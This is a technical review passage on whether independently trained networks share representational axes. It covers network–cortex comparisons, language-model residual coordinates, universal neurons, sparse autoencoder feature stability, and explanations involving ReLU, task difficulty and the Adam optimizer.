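### Networks compared with visual cortex

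A stricter score could also help researchers decide which networks model the brain better. Deep networks trained to recognise objects predict activity in the ventral visual stream, which supports object recognition. But they predict activity about as well in the dorsal stream, which neuroscientists associate with guiding actions, and in the lateral stream, which they associate with perceiving actions and social scenes. Vision transformers also do as well as convolutional networks, although only convolutional networks took some of their design from biology. Either all these networks model all three streams equally well, or the usual measures are too permissive to reveal the differences.

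Khosla and Williams tested this using the 1,000 shared photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset. They compared the three high-level streams with the second-to-last layer of four networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet50, AlexNet, the transformer ViT-B/16, and a hybrid in which a ResNet50 supplies the transformer's input. They computed the soft-matching score and a regression score for each combination.

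The regression scores were similar for all the networks and streams. Under soft matching, however, the convolutional networks matched the ventral stream better than the transformers did, and all four networks matched the ventral stream better than they matched the other two streams.

Differences in data quality between the streams probably do not explain the second finding, because noisier voxels should have lowered the regression scores too. Regression can combine thousands of units, so it may be flexible enough to predict almost any visual response, while a matching scores well only if single units behave like single voxels.

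The ranking of the networks is less certain, partly because the layers range in width from 768 units in ViT-B/16 to 4,096 in AlexNet, and soft matching must include every unit. The last hidden units of the convolutional networks also follow a ReLU and are often zero, while the transformer's outputs can be positive or negative. If voxels respond strongly to only a few photographs, sparse units may correlate better with them simply because both are sparse.

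Khosla and Williams describe using separate images for fitting and testing only for the regression. If they matched and scored the units on the same 1,000 photographs, even unrelated layers would score around 0.1. Rotating each network before matching it to the brain would show whether the convolutional networks do better because of their axes.

They note that the results agree with the usual understanding of these networks and brain regions. This is reassuring, but a measure can separate models without being the right one, and agreement with expectations is weak evidence when those expectations are themselves partly in question. Khosla and colleagues later reported the same general pattern, in which axis-based scores distinguish models that standard measures barely separate.

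### Sparse components and rotated transformers

Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, developed another measure that depends on the axes. Their method breaks the responses of each visual stream into a few sparsely active components, then compares the components across systems. The dominant components differed clearly between the ventral, dorsal and lateral streams.

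In simulations comparing an artificial representation with slightly rotated versions of itself, the component-based score fell further as the angle or the number of planes of rotation increased. Representational similarity analysis scored all the rotated versions as nearly identical to the original. The component-based approach also avoids a weakness of voxel matching, since a component can draw on many voxels and no single voxel needs a counterpart.

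Rotation can also improve the match between a network and the brain. Shah and Khosla compared DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, with areas V1 to V4 in four people. They used their two-level matching, which pairs layers as well as units, and a version of it that allows a rotation.

| Matching of visual cortex to DINOv2 | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level matching | 0.092 | 0.145 |
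| Single best layer for each area | 0.084 | 0.094 |

Shah and Khosla conclude that rotation is critical for finding the structure shared by the cortex and the model. This fits the fact that separately trained vision transformers lack common axes. If a model's axes are arbitrary, its units should need a rotation before they resemble voxels.

However, the gain was large only when the method could also combine several layers. With one layer per area, it was 0.010. Shah and Khosla also averaged the model's responses over all image positions before matching. Voxels in early visual areas respond to small parts of the visual field, so this averaging removes much of what distinguishes one voxel from another. The low scores may be due as much to the loss of position information as to the orientation of the axes.

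### What voxels can show about single neurons

Because a voxel pools so many neurons, two people's voxels can match almost perfectly even when their neurons hardly match at all.

Suppose a voxel contains n neurons. Each neuron carries a weak signal g that is common to that location in both brains, plus private activity of its own:

$$a_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,g+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_i\quad\text{in one brain},\qquad b_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,g+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,f_i\quad\text{in the other}.$$

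The signal and all the private terms have the same variance and are uncorrelated with each other. Any neuron in the first brain then correlates at ρ with any neuron at the same location in the second. Averaging over the voxel leaves the signal as it is and divides the variance of the private part by n, so the two voxels correlate at

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)/n}.$$

With ρ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the neurons correlate at 0.05 and the voxels at 0.98. Real voxels contain many more than 1,000 neurons, so an even weaker common signal would produce a similarly high voxel correlation, as long as scanner noise is small.

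Voxels can also match poorly when the underlying neurons match perfectly, so poor voxel matching is no evidence that the neurons differ. Suppose two brains have the same 1,000 uncorrelated neurons, and each brain's neurons are separately divided at random into ten voxels of 100. The permutation score for the neurons is 1. But a voxel in one brain shares only about ten neurons with any given voxel in the other, so the two correlate at about 0.1, and choosing the best pairing raises this only slightly.

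Voxel matching tests whether neurons with similar tuning cluster together, and whether the same kinds of cluster form in different people. If neurons were scattered regardless of tuning, every voxel would contain much the same mixture and none would respond selectively to faces or places. A native advantage for voxels means that these clusters recur across people.

Comparisons between networks and brains have the same limitation. When a network unit matches a voxel, its responses resemble the average activity of a patch of cortex. This can happen whether or not any individual neuron in the patch has the same tuning as the unit, so telling the two cases apart requires recordings from individual neurons.

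## Results in language models

There is less reason to expect shared axes in the residual stream of a language model than in a convolutional layer, because the architecture gives the residual stream's coordinates no special status. De Varda and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether separately trained language models share axes anyway. They found a native advantage in every pair of models they compared, but it was very small.

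### Twelve models and 627 sentences

The 12 models come from six families: GPT-2 in four sizes, Mamba in three, Llama 3.2 in two, and one each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Pythia. The smallest has 124 million parameters and the largest about 3 billion. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information through a text in a running memory instead of using attention as a transformer does. A second Pythia-160M, trained from a different random seed, served as a close comparison.

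De Varda and colleagues gave each model 627 sentences of 5 to 20 words, recorded the residual stream after each block, and averaged it over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each sentence. Each row of the response matrix is a sentence, and each column is a residual coordinate. To compare two models, they used four layers from each, at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its depth.

The match was scored by semi-matching on absolute correlation, with partners chosen on some sentences and scored on others. A score of 0.27 means that a typical target coordinate has a partner with an absolute correlation of about 0.27. Because several target coordinates may share a partner, the score doesn't mean, as a permutation score would, that the two models' coordinates can be paired one-to-one at that level.

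### A small advantage in every pair

The reference model, Pythia-160M, was compared with the 11 other models and with a version of itself trained from a second seed. The average score was 0.27 on native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive in all 12 pairs.

More than nine tenths of the native score therefore remains after the rotation. A correlation of 0.27 explains about 7% of the variance in a coordinate's responses, and a correlation of 0.25 explains about 6%. The relative gain of 8% is near the bottom of the range for convolutional classifiers, although those scores came from one-to-one matching. Kapoor and colleagues found no gain in vision transformers, but their comparison could have missed one this small.

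The twin models had the highest native score, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it lowered the other scores. Their extra similarity must therefore come mostly from shared geometry, because a preference for the same axes would have made the drop larger. The advantage also varied little with depth, at 0.022 for the first three depths and 0.020 for the last.

### How so small an effect can be so consistent

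The confidence interval implies that the difference had a standard deviation of about 0.009 across pairs. The average difference of 0.021 is more than two standard deviations above zero, so 12 positive results out of 12 are roughly what one should expect.

The spread is small because each pair's result is an average over hundreds or thousands of coordinates, four layers, ten rotations and both directions of comparison, so chance variation in individual coordinates mostly cancels out. Since every pair includes Pythia-160M, this consistency is good evidence that the effect is real for that model, but weaker evidence about language models in general.

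An average gain of 0.021 could mean that every coordinate matches 0.021 better than a rotated axis would, or that about 4% of the coordinates match 0.5 better and the rest gain nothing. In the second case, only a few coordinates would have real counterparts, and the others would be effectively arbitrary. The published averages can't distinguish these cases, but a histogram of the gain per coordinate could.

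### Matching coordinates to brain responses

The 627 sentences came from two brain-imaging experiments, so de Varda and colleagues could also match model coordinates to voxels. They used data from nine people and looked at the language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonwords. In each person they kept the 273 most reliable of 1,364 voxels.

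| Experiment | Sentences | People | Native score | Rotated score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 384 | 8 | 0.065 | 0.054 | 17% |
| Experiment 3 | 243 | 6 | 0.071 | 0.052 | 27% |

All 12 models scored lower after rotation in both experiments. As with the model pairs, this consistency is across models. All the brain data come from the same nine people, five of whom took part in both experiments.

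Scanner noise partly explains the low scores. A voxel's responses to the same sentences in two sessions had an average correlation of 0.089 in Experiment 2 and 0.131 in Experiment 3. Averaging over three sessions, the usual number, reduces the noise enough that a perfect model of a voxel could reach a correlation of about 0.5, by the standard formula for the reliability of an average. This estimate is somewhat too high because the team used the same data to select reliable voxels. Even so, a single model coordinate captures only a small part of what is predictable.

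The result of Experiment 3 depends on whether units are matched by signed or absolute correlation. With signed correlation, the advantage of the native axes became marginal, while the study's other conclusions held. De Varda and colleagues traced the change to the largest GPT-2 model. In its late layers, every coordinate carries one shared signal with the same sign. A random rotation mixes the signs, so voxels of either sign can be matched to rotated axes, but only voxels of one sign can be matched to native axes. Using absolute correlation removes this disadvantage for the native axes.

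### Linguistic features and the best rotation

De Varda and colleagues also tested whether single coordinates line up with properties that people can name, by replacing the second model with labels or ratings. In the Wug test, the labels mark whether an invented word has a well-formed ending. They also used 12 sub-tasks from BLiMP, which pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. The hypernymy test contrasts phrases such as "caterpillars, and other insects" with "caterpillars, and other gems". The remaining targets were human ratings of 13,372 words on six senses and three emotional dimensions.

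| Target | Native gain over rotated | Models with a gain | Score of the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings (Wug) | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Syntax (BLiMP) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Hypernymy | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

The average gain was positive on all 12 BLiMP sub-tasks and statistically significant on eight. The gain tended to be larger for agreement and irregular word forms than for contrasts that involve only sentence structure.

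The best rotation, in the last column, beat the native axes for all 12 models on every target. For these features, though, the ceiling is the score of a linear probe. When the target is a single label, such as grammatical or ungrammatical, a rotation can point one axis in any direction, so the best rotated axis is the weighted sum of units that correlates best with the label. The gap between native and best scores then shows that, as expected, no single unit predicts grammaticality as well as a weighted sum of hundreds of them.

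A single rotation can beat the native axes on all 16 tasks. When de Varda and colleagues fitted one rotation to all the tasks together, the scores differed by at most 0.015 from those obtained with a separate rotation for each task. The same reasoning helps explain this result. The 16 tasks involve only 23 labels and ratings, while even the narrowest models have 768 coordinates, so each label or rating can have its own axis.

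The ceiling is more demanding for the comparison between models, because one rotation has to work for hundreds of target coordinates at once. The best rotation found beat the native axes in all 12 pairs, by a margin that de Varda and colleagues describe as large but show only in a plot. The true margin may be larger, because a rotation of 768 axes has 294,528 free angles and the search had only about 376 sentences from which to learn them.

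### What "partially canonical" covers

De Varda and colleagues call axes arbitrary if they match no better than random ones, fully canonical if no rotation could improve the match, and partially canonical if they fall in between. They summarise their results as random < native ≪ optimal, meaning that native axes match better than random ones but much worse than optimally rotated ones.

The label is accurate but covers a lot of ground, since axes just above random and axes just below the ceiling would both earn it. The share of the available gain that the native axes achieve is more informative. When the team repeated the brain comparison with all 1,364 language voxels, they obtained these scores:

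| Experiment | Rotated | Native | Best rotation | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 | 35% |
| Experiment 3 | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 | 35% |

Noise makes a good rotation hard to find in brain data, so the 35% figure is probably too high. Between models, whose responses have no noise, the native axes fall further short of a good rotation.

They also predicted every linguistic feature from all of a layer's coordinates and measured how unevenly the weights were spread. In every model, a few coordinates had a larger share of the total weight in the native basis than under random rotations. This is a weak test, because a rotation mixes hundreds of weights together and pushes their distribution towards a bell curve, so any unevenness in the native weights will stand out. The test also examines one model at a time, so it can't show that the heavily weighted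 coordinates recur in another model.

### Growth during training

De Varda and colleagues tracked the native advantage from the start of training, using checkpoints published by Pythia's developers. They took 29 checkpoints for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they compared two models of the same size that differed in random seed and training data order.

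Before training, the advantage averaged 0.003, not significantly different from zero. By the final training step (143,000), it averaged 0.014 and was between 0.009 and 0.017 at every model size. So the architecture contributes little, if anything, and training produces most of the effect.

The paper places the largest increase after about 30,000 steps, which is only about a fifth of the way through training. It describes this as late, but its checkpoints are spaced logarithmically. The advantage built up over the rest of training and was still growing at the last checkpoint.

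In all but the smallest size, the raw native, rotated and best scores rose together to a peak between steps 500 and 2,000, fell, and then partly recovered. Meanwhile, a measure of geometry that ignores the axes kept rising in the two largest sizes. The advantage of the models' coordinates over random axes was slowly increasing, but someone who followed only the native score might conclude that the coordinates matched less well than before.

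### A rotation that looks random

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a study of nine Pythia-70m models, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. McCann fitted the Procrustes rotation R between the residual streams of models with different seeds and found it statistically indistinguishable from a random rotation. The distance between R and the identity matrix was 31.99, compared with $\sqrt{2\cdot 512}=32.00$ for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. R's rotation angles also matched the distribution for a random rotation.

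Two models with the same coordinates in a different order would have passed both tests too. A permutation that moves every coordinate is also exactly $\sqrt{2\cdot 512}$ from the identity, and a random permutation rotates the space through angles spread almost evenly around the circle.

McCann's distance from R to the nearest permutation is more relevant. For any permutation P,

$$\|R-P\|^2 = 2N(1-\bar r),$$

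where $\bar r$ is the average of the N entries of R that P selects. The reported distance of 29.6 gives $\bar r = 0.144$. McCann attributes this entirely to the search for the best permutation. But a random rotation of 512 axes should reach only 0.12 to 0.13, which corresponds to a distance of 29.8 to 30.0. The small remainder might reflect a slight preference for shared axes, or a few coordinates with very large responses that line up in every model. It could also disappear if the search allowed sign flips, which raise the chance level. Running random matrices through the same search would settle the matter. In any case, the result rules out closely matching residual coordinates, and an advantage of one or two hundredths is compatible with it.

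### Neurons inside the MLP blocks

The activation function is applied to each MLP neuron separately, so there is more reason to expect individual neurons to recur across models. Gurnee and colleagues made the first large count in 2024, using 100 million tokens of text. They measured each neuron's excess correlation, which is how much more strongly it correlates with its best match in another model than with its best match in a rotated layer, averaged over four other seeds. In one GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

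A neuron with a good match in one seed usually had one in the others. For the universal neurons, the best correlation differed by only 0.105 on average between the best-matching and worst-matching seeds. Matched neurons also tended to be at similar depths. Many of the universal neurons had a recognisable role, such as responding to tokens that begin with a particular letter, tokens that follow a comma, or medical text.

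A later replication, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training and counted universal neurons at three thresholds.

| Excess correlation above | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The share roughly doubles with each step down in the threshold, so the claim that "about 5% of neurons are universal" means little without the threshold of 0.5. The replication also compared the reference model with one other model at a time, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged the excess across four, which may be part of why the replication's share is higher.

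Most of these universal neurons appeared early in training. At the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through, their share was already over 80% of its value at 300,000 steps. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Residual coordinates in Pythia gained most of their smaller advantage after a similar point in training. This suggests that neurons settle before residual coordinates do, but only weakly, because the models and measures differ.

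*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* also reports that silencing the universal neurons changes the model's predictions substantially, while silencing all the others changes them very little. This would make about 94% of the MLP neurons nearly dispensable, which is hard to believe. The control needs checking before anyone concludes that the model's predictions depend mainly on universal neurons.

### Features learned by sparse autoencoders

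The latents of a sparse autoencoder are another set of axes that might recur. In most of this work, researchers train several autoencoders on the same language model, so any disagreement comes from the autoencoders' random initializations rather than from differences between models.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. They used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest average cosine similarity between encoder vectors, and did the same for decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both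 cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

By this standard, 42% of latents were shared. In a larger test on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the share was 30%. Adding more runs reduced the proportion of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given one still had no partner in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had clear interpretations, so a single autoencoder misses features that another would find.

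Chance can't explain the shared features, because among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction has a cosine of only about 0.16 with it. Requiring two high cosines also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the encoder and decoder pairings can largely coincide while far fewer pairs are strongly aligned.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream and estimated how often each latent reappears. A latent counted as reappearing in another autoencoder if the cosine between its decoder vector and one of that autoencoder's was at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and 10% were unstable (at most 5%). These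 results look better than 42% partly because the criterion ignores the encoder. The autoencoders were also half the size. Matching latents one-to-one made almost no difference.

The autoencoder's design matters more. The 52% applies to a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the 64 most active latents for each token. An older type penalises total activity. At a similar level of activity, 81% of its latents were stable and almost none were unstable, but it reproduced less of the variance in the model's responses (83%, compared with 89% for TopK). Paulo and Belrose also found the older type more consistent across seeds.

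The unstable latents rarely reappear individually, but together they span nearly the same subspace in every run, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This resembles the arbitrary basis hypothesis on a small scale, because the runs share the plane but not the axes within it.

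In a control on a GPT-2 with random weights, stable latents nearly vanished, although automatic methods still produced plausible explanations for many latents. Recurrence therefore detects something that a plausible explanation does not. But two matched latents may not have the same function. In image encoders, Li (2026) found in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* that removing a latent had nearly the same effect as removing its match for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. When the matches were shuffled, no pairs met this standard.

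McCann reports a much higher figure: at least 99% of latents at intermediate layers have a match across separately trained Pythia-70m models. However, the threshold was 0.5 instead of 0.7, and the cosines compare directions in two different coordinate systems. McCann also found that an autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another's responses worse than a constant guess would, until a rotation aligned the two. If the coordinate systems are as unrelated as this suggests, shared features can't explain an average cosine above 0.9, but it could arise if the autoencoders started from the same random weights and kept part of them. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, which all started from the same seed.

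### Why the scores need their own baselines

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure for several kinds of axis, pairing each axis with its most correlated partner. Across four language models of about 1 billion parameters, the median correlation was 0.14 for residual coordinates and 0.45 for autoencoder latents. It was 0.77 for two autoencoders trained on the same model from different seeds.

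The score for residual coordinates varies between studies, so this comparison does not establish that latents are three times as universal. De Varda and colleagues obtained 0.27 for residual coordinates with a similar kind of matching, but they averaged responses over whole sentences, whereas Ognev and colleagues compared individual positions in a text. The two studies also used different models and layers. Scores also have to be read against their rotated baselines. A score of 0.27 with a rotated baseline of 0.25 shows almost no agreement on axes, and a score of 0.14 would show more if its rotated baseline were 0.05.

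| What is matched | Result | What it should be compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Residual coordinates, sentence averages | 0.27 | 0.25 after rotation |
| Residual coordinates, text positions | 0.14 | the same search after rotation |
| MLP neurons across seeds | 1% to 6% above 0.5 | rotated score, already subtracted |
| Latents across models | 0.45 | the same search on untrained models |
| Latents across seeds, one model | 42% with cosines of at least 0.7 | about 0.16 for random directions |

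The baselines depend on the type of axis. Residual coordinates are active on every input and often share signals, which keeps their scores high after rotation. Universal MLP neurons are seldom active, which lowers their rotated scores. Each residual coordinate is also matched against one or two thousand candidates, and each latent against tens of thousands.

Rotating the model's axes does not give a baseline for scores between autoencoder latents, because an autoencoder trained on rotated responses can rotate its own weights and learn the same latents, with the same reconstruction error and sparsity. A high score between latents is therefore evidence that the models share directions, whether or not their native axes agree. To find the score expected by chance, researchers need to retrain the autoencoders on a model with random weights, as Gerasimov and colleagues did, and then repeat the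 search for matching latents.

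## Why independently trained networks might share axes

Separately trained networks share axes to some extent in convolutional layers, very slightly in the residual streams of language models, and not measurably in the class tokens of vision transformers. Researchers have attributed the shared axes to the activation function, the task, the optimiser and the way later computation uses a layer's output. A full explanation must show why some axes are special within each network and why different networks put the same features on those axes. Most of the proposals explain the first much better than the second.

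### The activation function

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the ReLU stops the axes from rotating freely because it leaves no negative values. Suppose two networks' responses after the ReLU differ only by an orthogonal matrix Q, so that a response x in one network becomes Qx in the other. Neither x nor Qx can contain a negative number. If Q keeps every non-negative vector non-negative, it can only reorder the units.

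To prove this, let $e_i$ be the response in which unit i has the value 1 and all others are 0. Then $Qe_i$ is the ith column of Q, so no column of Q can contain a negative entry. Any two different columns of an orthogonal matrix have an inner product of zero:

$$\sum_k Q_{ki}Q_{kj}=0.$$

This sum is zero and none of its terms is negative, so every term is zero, and no row can have positive entries in two columns. Each of the N columns has length 1, so it has at least one positive entry. Since there are only N rows, each column has exactly one positive entry, and that entry is 1. Q is therefore a permutation matrix.

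The proof relies on responses in which one unit is active alone, and real layers may not produce any. If the responses of two units always have a ratio between 1:2 and 2:1, they lie in a narrow cone, and a rotation of up to 26 degrees in either direction keeps them positive. It isn't enough for every unit to be silent sometimes, either. Suppose three units give the responses (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) to three inputs. The matrix

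$$Q=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}-1&2&2\\2&-1&2\\2&2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

is orthogonal and turns (1, 1, 0) into (1/3, 1/3, 4/3). The other two responses also stay positive, yet Q is not a permutation.

The argument holds only if responses fill the non-negative region, or at least come close to its edges in many different combinations. Sparse layers come closer to meeting this condition than layers in which most units are active most of the time. A completely random rotation of any wide layer makes about half the values negative, but smaller rotations may keep them non-negative.

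The argument also assumes that the two networks differ only by a rotation. Two ReLU layers could both fill the non-negative region and still have no feature in common. The ReLU can therefore explain why networks with shared geometry also share units, but not why they share that geometry.

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested whether the activation function determines a network's axes. Bird trained small autoencoders, which compress and then reconstruct images, on handwritten digits and small photographs. The networks applied the nonlinear function tanh along a chosen set of directions instead of to each unit. One layer of 24 units had 48 such directions. Bird used gradient descent with momentum, and random starting weights with no preferred axes, so that neither the optimizer nor the starting weights could favour the units.

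To measure alignment, Bird swept a cone through the planes between pairs of chosen directions and counted the responses that fell inside it. After training, the responses clustered around the chosen directions or systematically avoided them, and did not align with the units. This pattern was absent before training. The layer had no activation function immediately before it, so the clustering must have come from the learned weights. This is strong evidence that the activation function makes axes special within a network. But Bird examined each network separately, so the experiment doesn't show that two networks would put the same feature on the same direction.

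Kapoor and colleagues use the same reasoning to suggest why vision transformers showed no native advantage. The MLP blocks of these models use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that lets some small negative values through, and their penultimate layer often has no nonlinearity. Both properties would leave the representation freer to rotate.

The better explanation is that the class token belongs to the residual stream, which has no activation function of its own. The proof above doesn't hold for GELU, but GELU still acts on each unit separately, so it doesn't make the axes interchangeable. Some MLP neurons in GPT-2, which also uses GELU, recur across random seeds.

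### The task

Networks that solve the same hard task may resemble each other because hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones. Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi formalize this idea, known as the contravariance principle, in *Contravariance Theory*. Their main theorem gives conditions under which networks that agree up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) must also match unit by unit.

Let z be the list of inputs to the ReLU, written ρ, at some layer of network A. The corresponding list at the next layer is

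$$\Phi_A(z)=W\rho(z)+b.$$

Unit j counts as used if $z_j$ is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and the next layer gives the unit a non-zero weight. The difficulty of the task, m(ε), is the smallest number of used units in this layer that lets a network of the same overall design reach a loss of ε or less.

The theorem assumes that affine maps carry A's values exactly onto B's at this layer and the next, without merging distinct points. It also assumes that each used unit switches on and off at a boundary no other unit shares. Under these assumptions, every used unit in A has its own counterpart in B, and at least a fraction m(ε)/d of the layer's d units have counterparts.

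The proof follows the kinks in $\Phi_A$. Call the two affine maps E and E′. Crossing from A to B before the nonlinear step must give the same result as crossing after it:

$$\Phi_B(Ez)=E'\,\Phi_A(z).$$

$\Phi_A$ is affine except where some $z_j$ passes through zero. There its slope changes by an amount proportional to the jth column of W, which is not zero if the unit is used. E′ cannot turn a non-zero change into zero, so the right-hand side has a kink at that boundary, and the left-hand side must have one too. But the left-hand side can only have kinks where one of B's units passes through zero. Some unit i in B must therefore switch at the same boundary, at least along a stretch of it. Two affine functions that are zero on the same boundary are proportional, so

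$$(Ez)_i=\alpha z_j,\qquad \alpha\neq0.$$

The inputs to the two units are then perfectly correlated, or perfectly anticorrelated if α is negative. This proof works even if the responses don't fill the non-negative region. A similar proof applies to softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, using curvature instead of kinks.

Yamins and Nayebi also prove that affine agreement at the last layer alone can force units to match at earlier layers, an effect they call zippering. The networks must be minimal, with no redundant units, and the effect can still fail for some weight settings, though randomly chosen weights would almost never be among them. Training does not choose weights at random, and they leave open whether it leads networks towards these exceptions.

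Real networks meet these assumptions only in part. Affine agreement is never exact, and regression scores between separately trained classifiers fall with depth. There are approximate versions of both theorems. For zippering, the guaranteed share of matched units at layer r is

$$1-\frac{e^2\prod_{\ell}L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2 d_r},$$

where e is the mismatch at the last layer compared, $d_r$ is the width of layer r, and θ is how close a match must be to count. $L_\ell$ limits how much an error can grow in one step back through the network. If every $L_\ell$ were 2, ten steps would multiply e² by about a million. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these constants for real networks, so the bound may guarantee nothing in practice.

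They also haven't measured how many units a task requires. They argue that the required share of a layer's units is probably moderate or high, because layers are fairly narrow for the range of images or text they handle, and because larger language models keep improving. Pruning networks or retraining them at smaller widths could test this. If a task needs only 100 of a layer's 512 units, the theorem guarantees counterparts for about 20% of them. The theorem also counts duplicate units once, so networks with different numbers of copies can still have lower permutation scores.

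One finding that Yamins and Nayebi cite as evidence for shared axes seems to point the other way. Thobani and colleagues found that separately trained networks resembling AlexNet are close to linearly aligned just before each nonlinear step and much less so just after it. Yamins and Nayebi take the drop as a sign that the task uses the units. But the ReLU ρ satisfies ρ(αt) = αρ(t) for positive α, so if one unit is a positively scaled copy of another before the ReLU, it is still a scaled copy after it. A large drop therefore suggests that many units do not match, unless many of the matches have a negative α.

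In transformers, the theory applies to MLP neurons and attention heads but not to residual coordinates. It is therefore consistent with the lack of a native advantage in the class tokens of vision transformers, and it predicts an advantage in those models' MLP neurons. As de Varda and colleagues point out, it does not predict the small advantage they found in the residual streams of language models.

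### Alignment in the first epoch

Kapoor and colleagues argue that their training results challenge contravariance. They measured Procrustes scores between pairs of image classifiers over the first ten epochs and found that most of the increase came within the first, well before accuracy peaked. They saw the same early rise when they compared each checkpoint with a fully trained network, and in networks trained without labels. In the Pythia language models, alignment peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens and then levelled off or fell slightly, although the models' predictions kept improving up to 300 billion. They conclude that shared input statistics, architecture and early training matter more for alignment than the final solution to the task.

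This is good evidence against the idea that networks converge only once they perform so well that few solutions remain, but weaker evidence that the task has no influence. One epoch of ImageNet covers about 1.3 million images, and Kapoor and colleagues do not establish when during that epoch the networks aligned. They also acknowledge that their measures could miss later changes. The theorem gives a lower limit on alignment, so networks that exceed this limit early in training do not contradict the theorem.

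A Procrustes score doesn't depend on the axes, so the finding is about geometry and can't show when the units came to match. In Pythia, the native advantage that de Varda and colleagues tracked grew most after about 60 billion tokens, long after the Procrustes score had peaked.

### The optimiser

Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of its squared gradient. Apart from some corrections early in training, it then updates the weight by

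$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon},$$

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. Because each weight has its own divisor, the update depends on the coordinate system.

Suppose two weights have the gradient (1, 0.1). Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the signs, so it changes both weights by the same amount, along the direction (1, 1). On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (0.78, −0.64). Adam again takes steps of equal size along both axes, but with opposite signs, which is a step along (1, 0) in the original coordinates. Gradient descent would move along (1, 0.1) in both cases.

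Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that Adam is unaffected by reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs, but is affected by other rotations. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, and the newer optimisers Muon and Shampoo are unaffected by any rotation. Singh also tested this in attention heads, where attention scores depend on two weight matrices only through their product, so rotating both matrices together leaves the head's function unchanged. Copies of a transformer that differed only by such rotations remained equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products were 56% apart.

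Elhage and colleagues came to suspect the Adam optimiser by ruling out other causes. In their 2023 study of a 200-million-parameter transformer, some residual coordinates took extreme values. They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for distributions with more extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of each token's response should follow a bell curve. The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. The effect remained when they removed the axis-dependent parts of layer normalisation, a step that rescales the responses.

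They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that read from it and write to it. When all layers shared one rotation, kurtosis in the residual stream fell to 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates the layers computed in. When every read and write had a different rotation, the extreme values almost disappeared there too. Both models performed as well as an ordinary one. The special axes therefore seem to be a side effect of training that isn't needed for good performance, and they emerge mainly when many layers share the same coordinates.

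In 2024, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value under Adam but stayed close to the bell-curve value under gradient descent. The two models reached the same loss, although Adam needed about one sixteenth as many steps. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that a lower learning rate or a larger ε reduces the growth in kurtosis. The effect of ε makes sense because a larger ε makes the divisors more alike and brings Adam closer to gradient descent.

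Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space. Elhage and colleagues saw no such loss in their rotated models, probably because they rotated the responses, while Adam still updated the weights in their usual coordinates.

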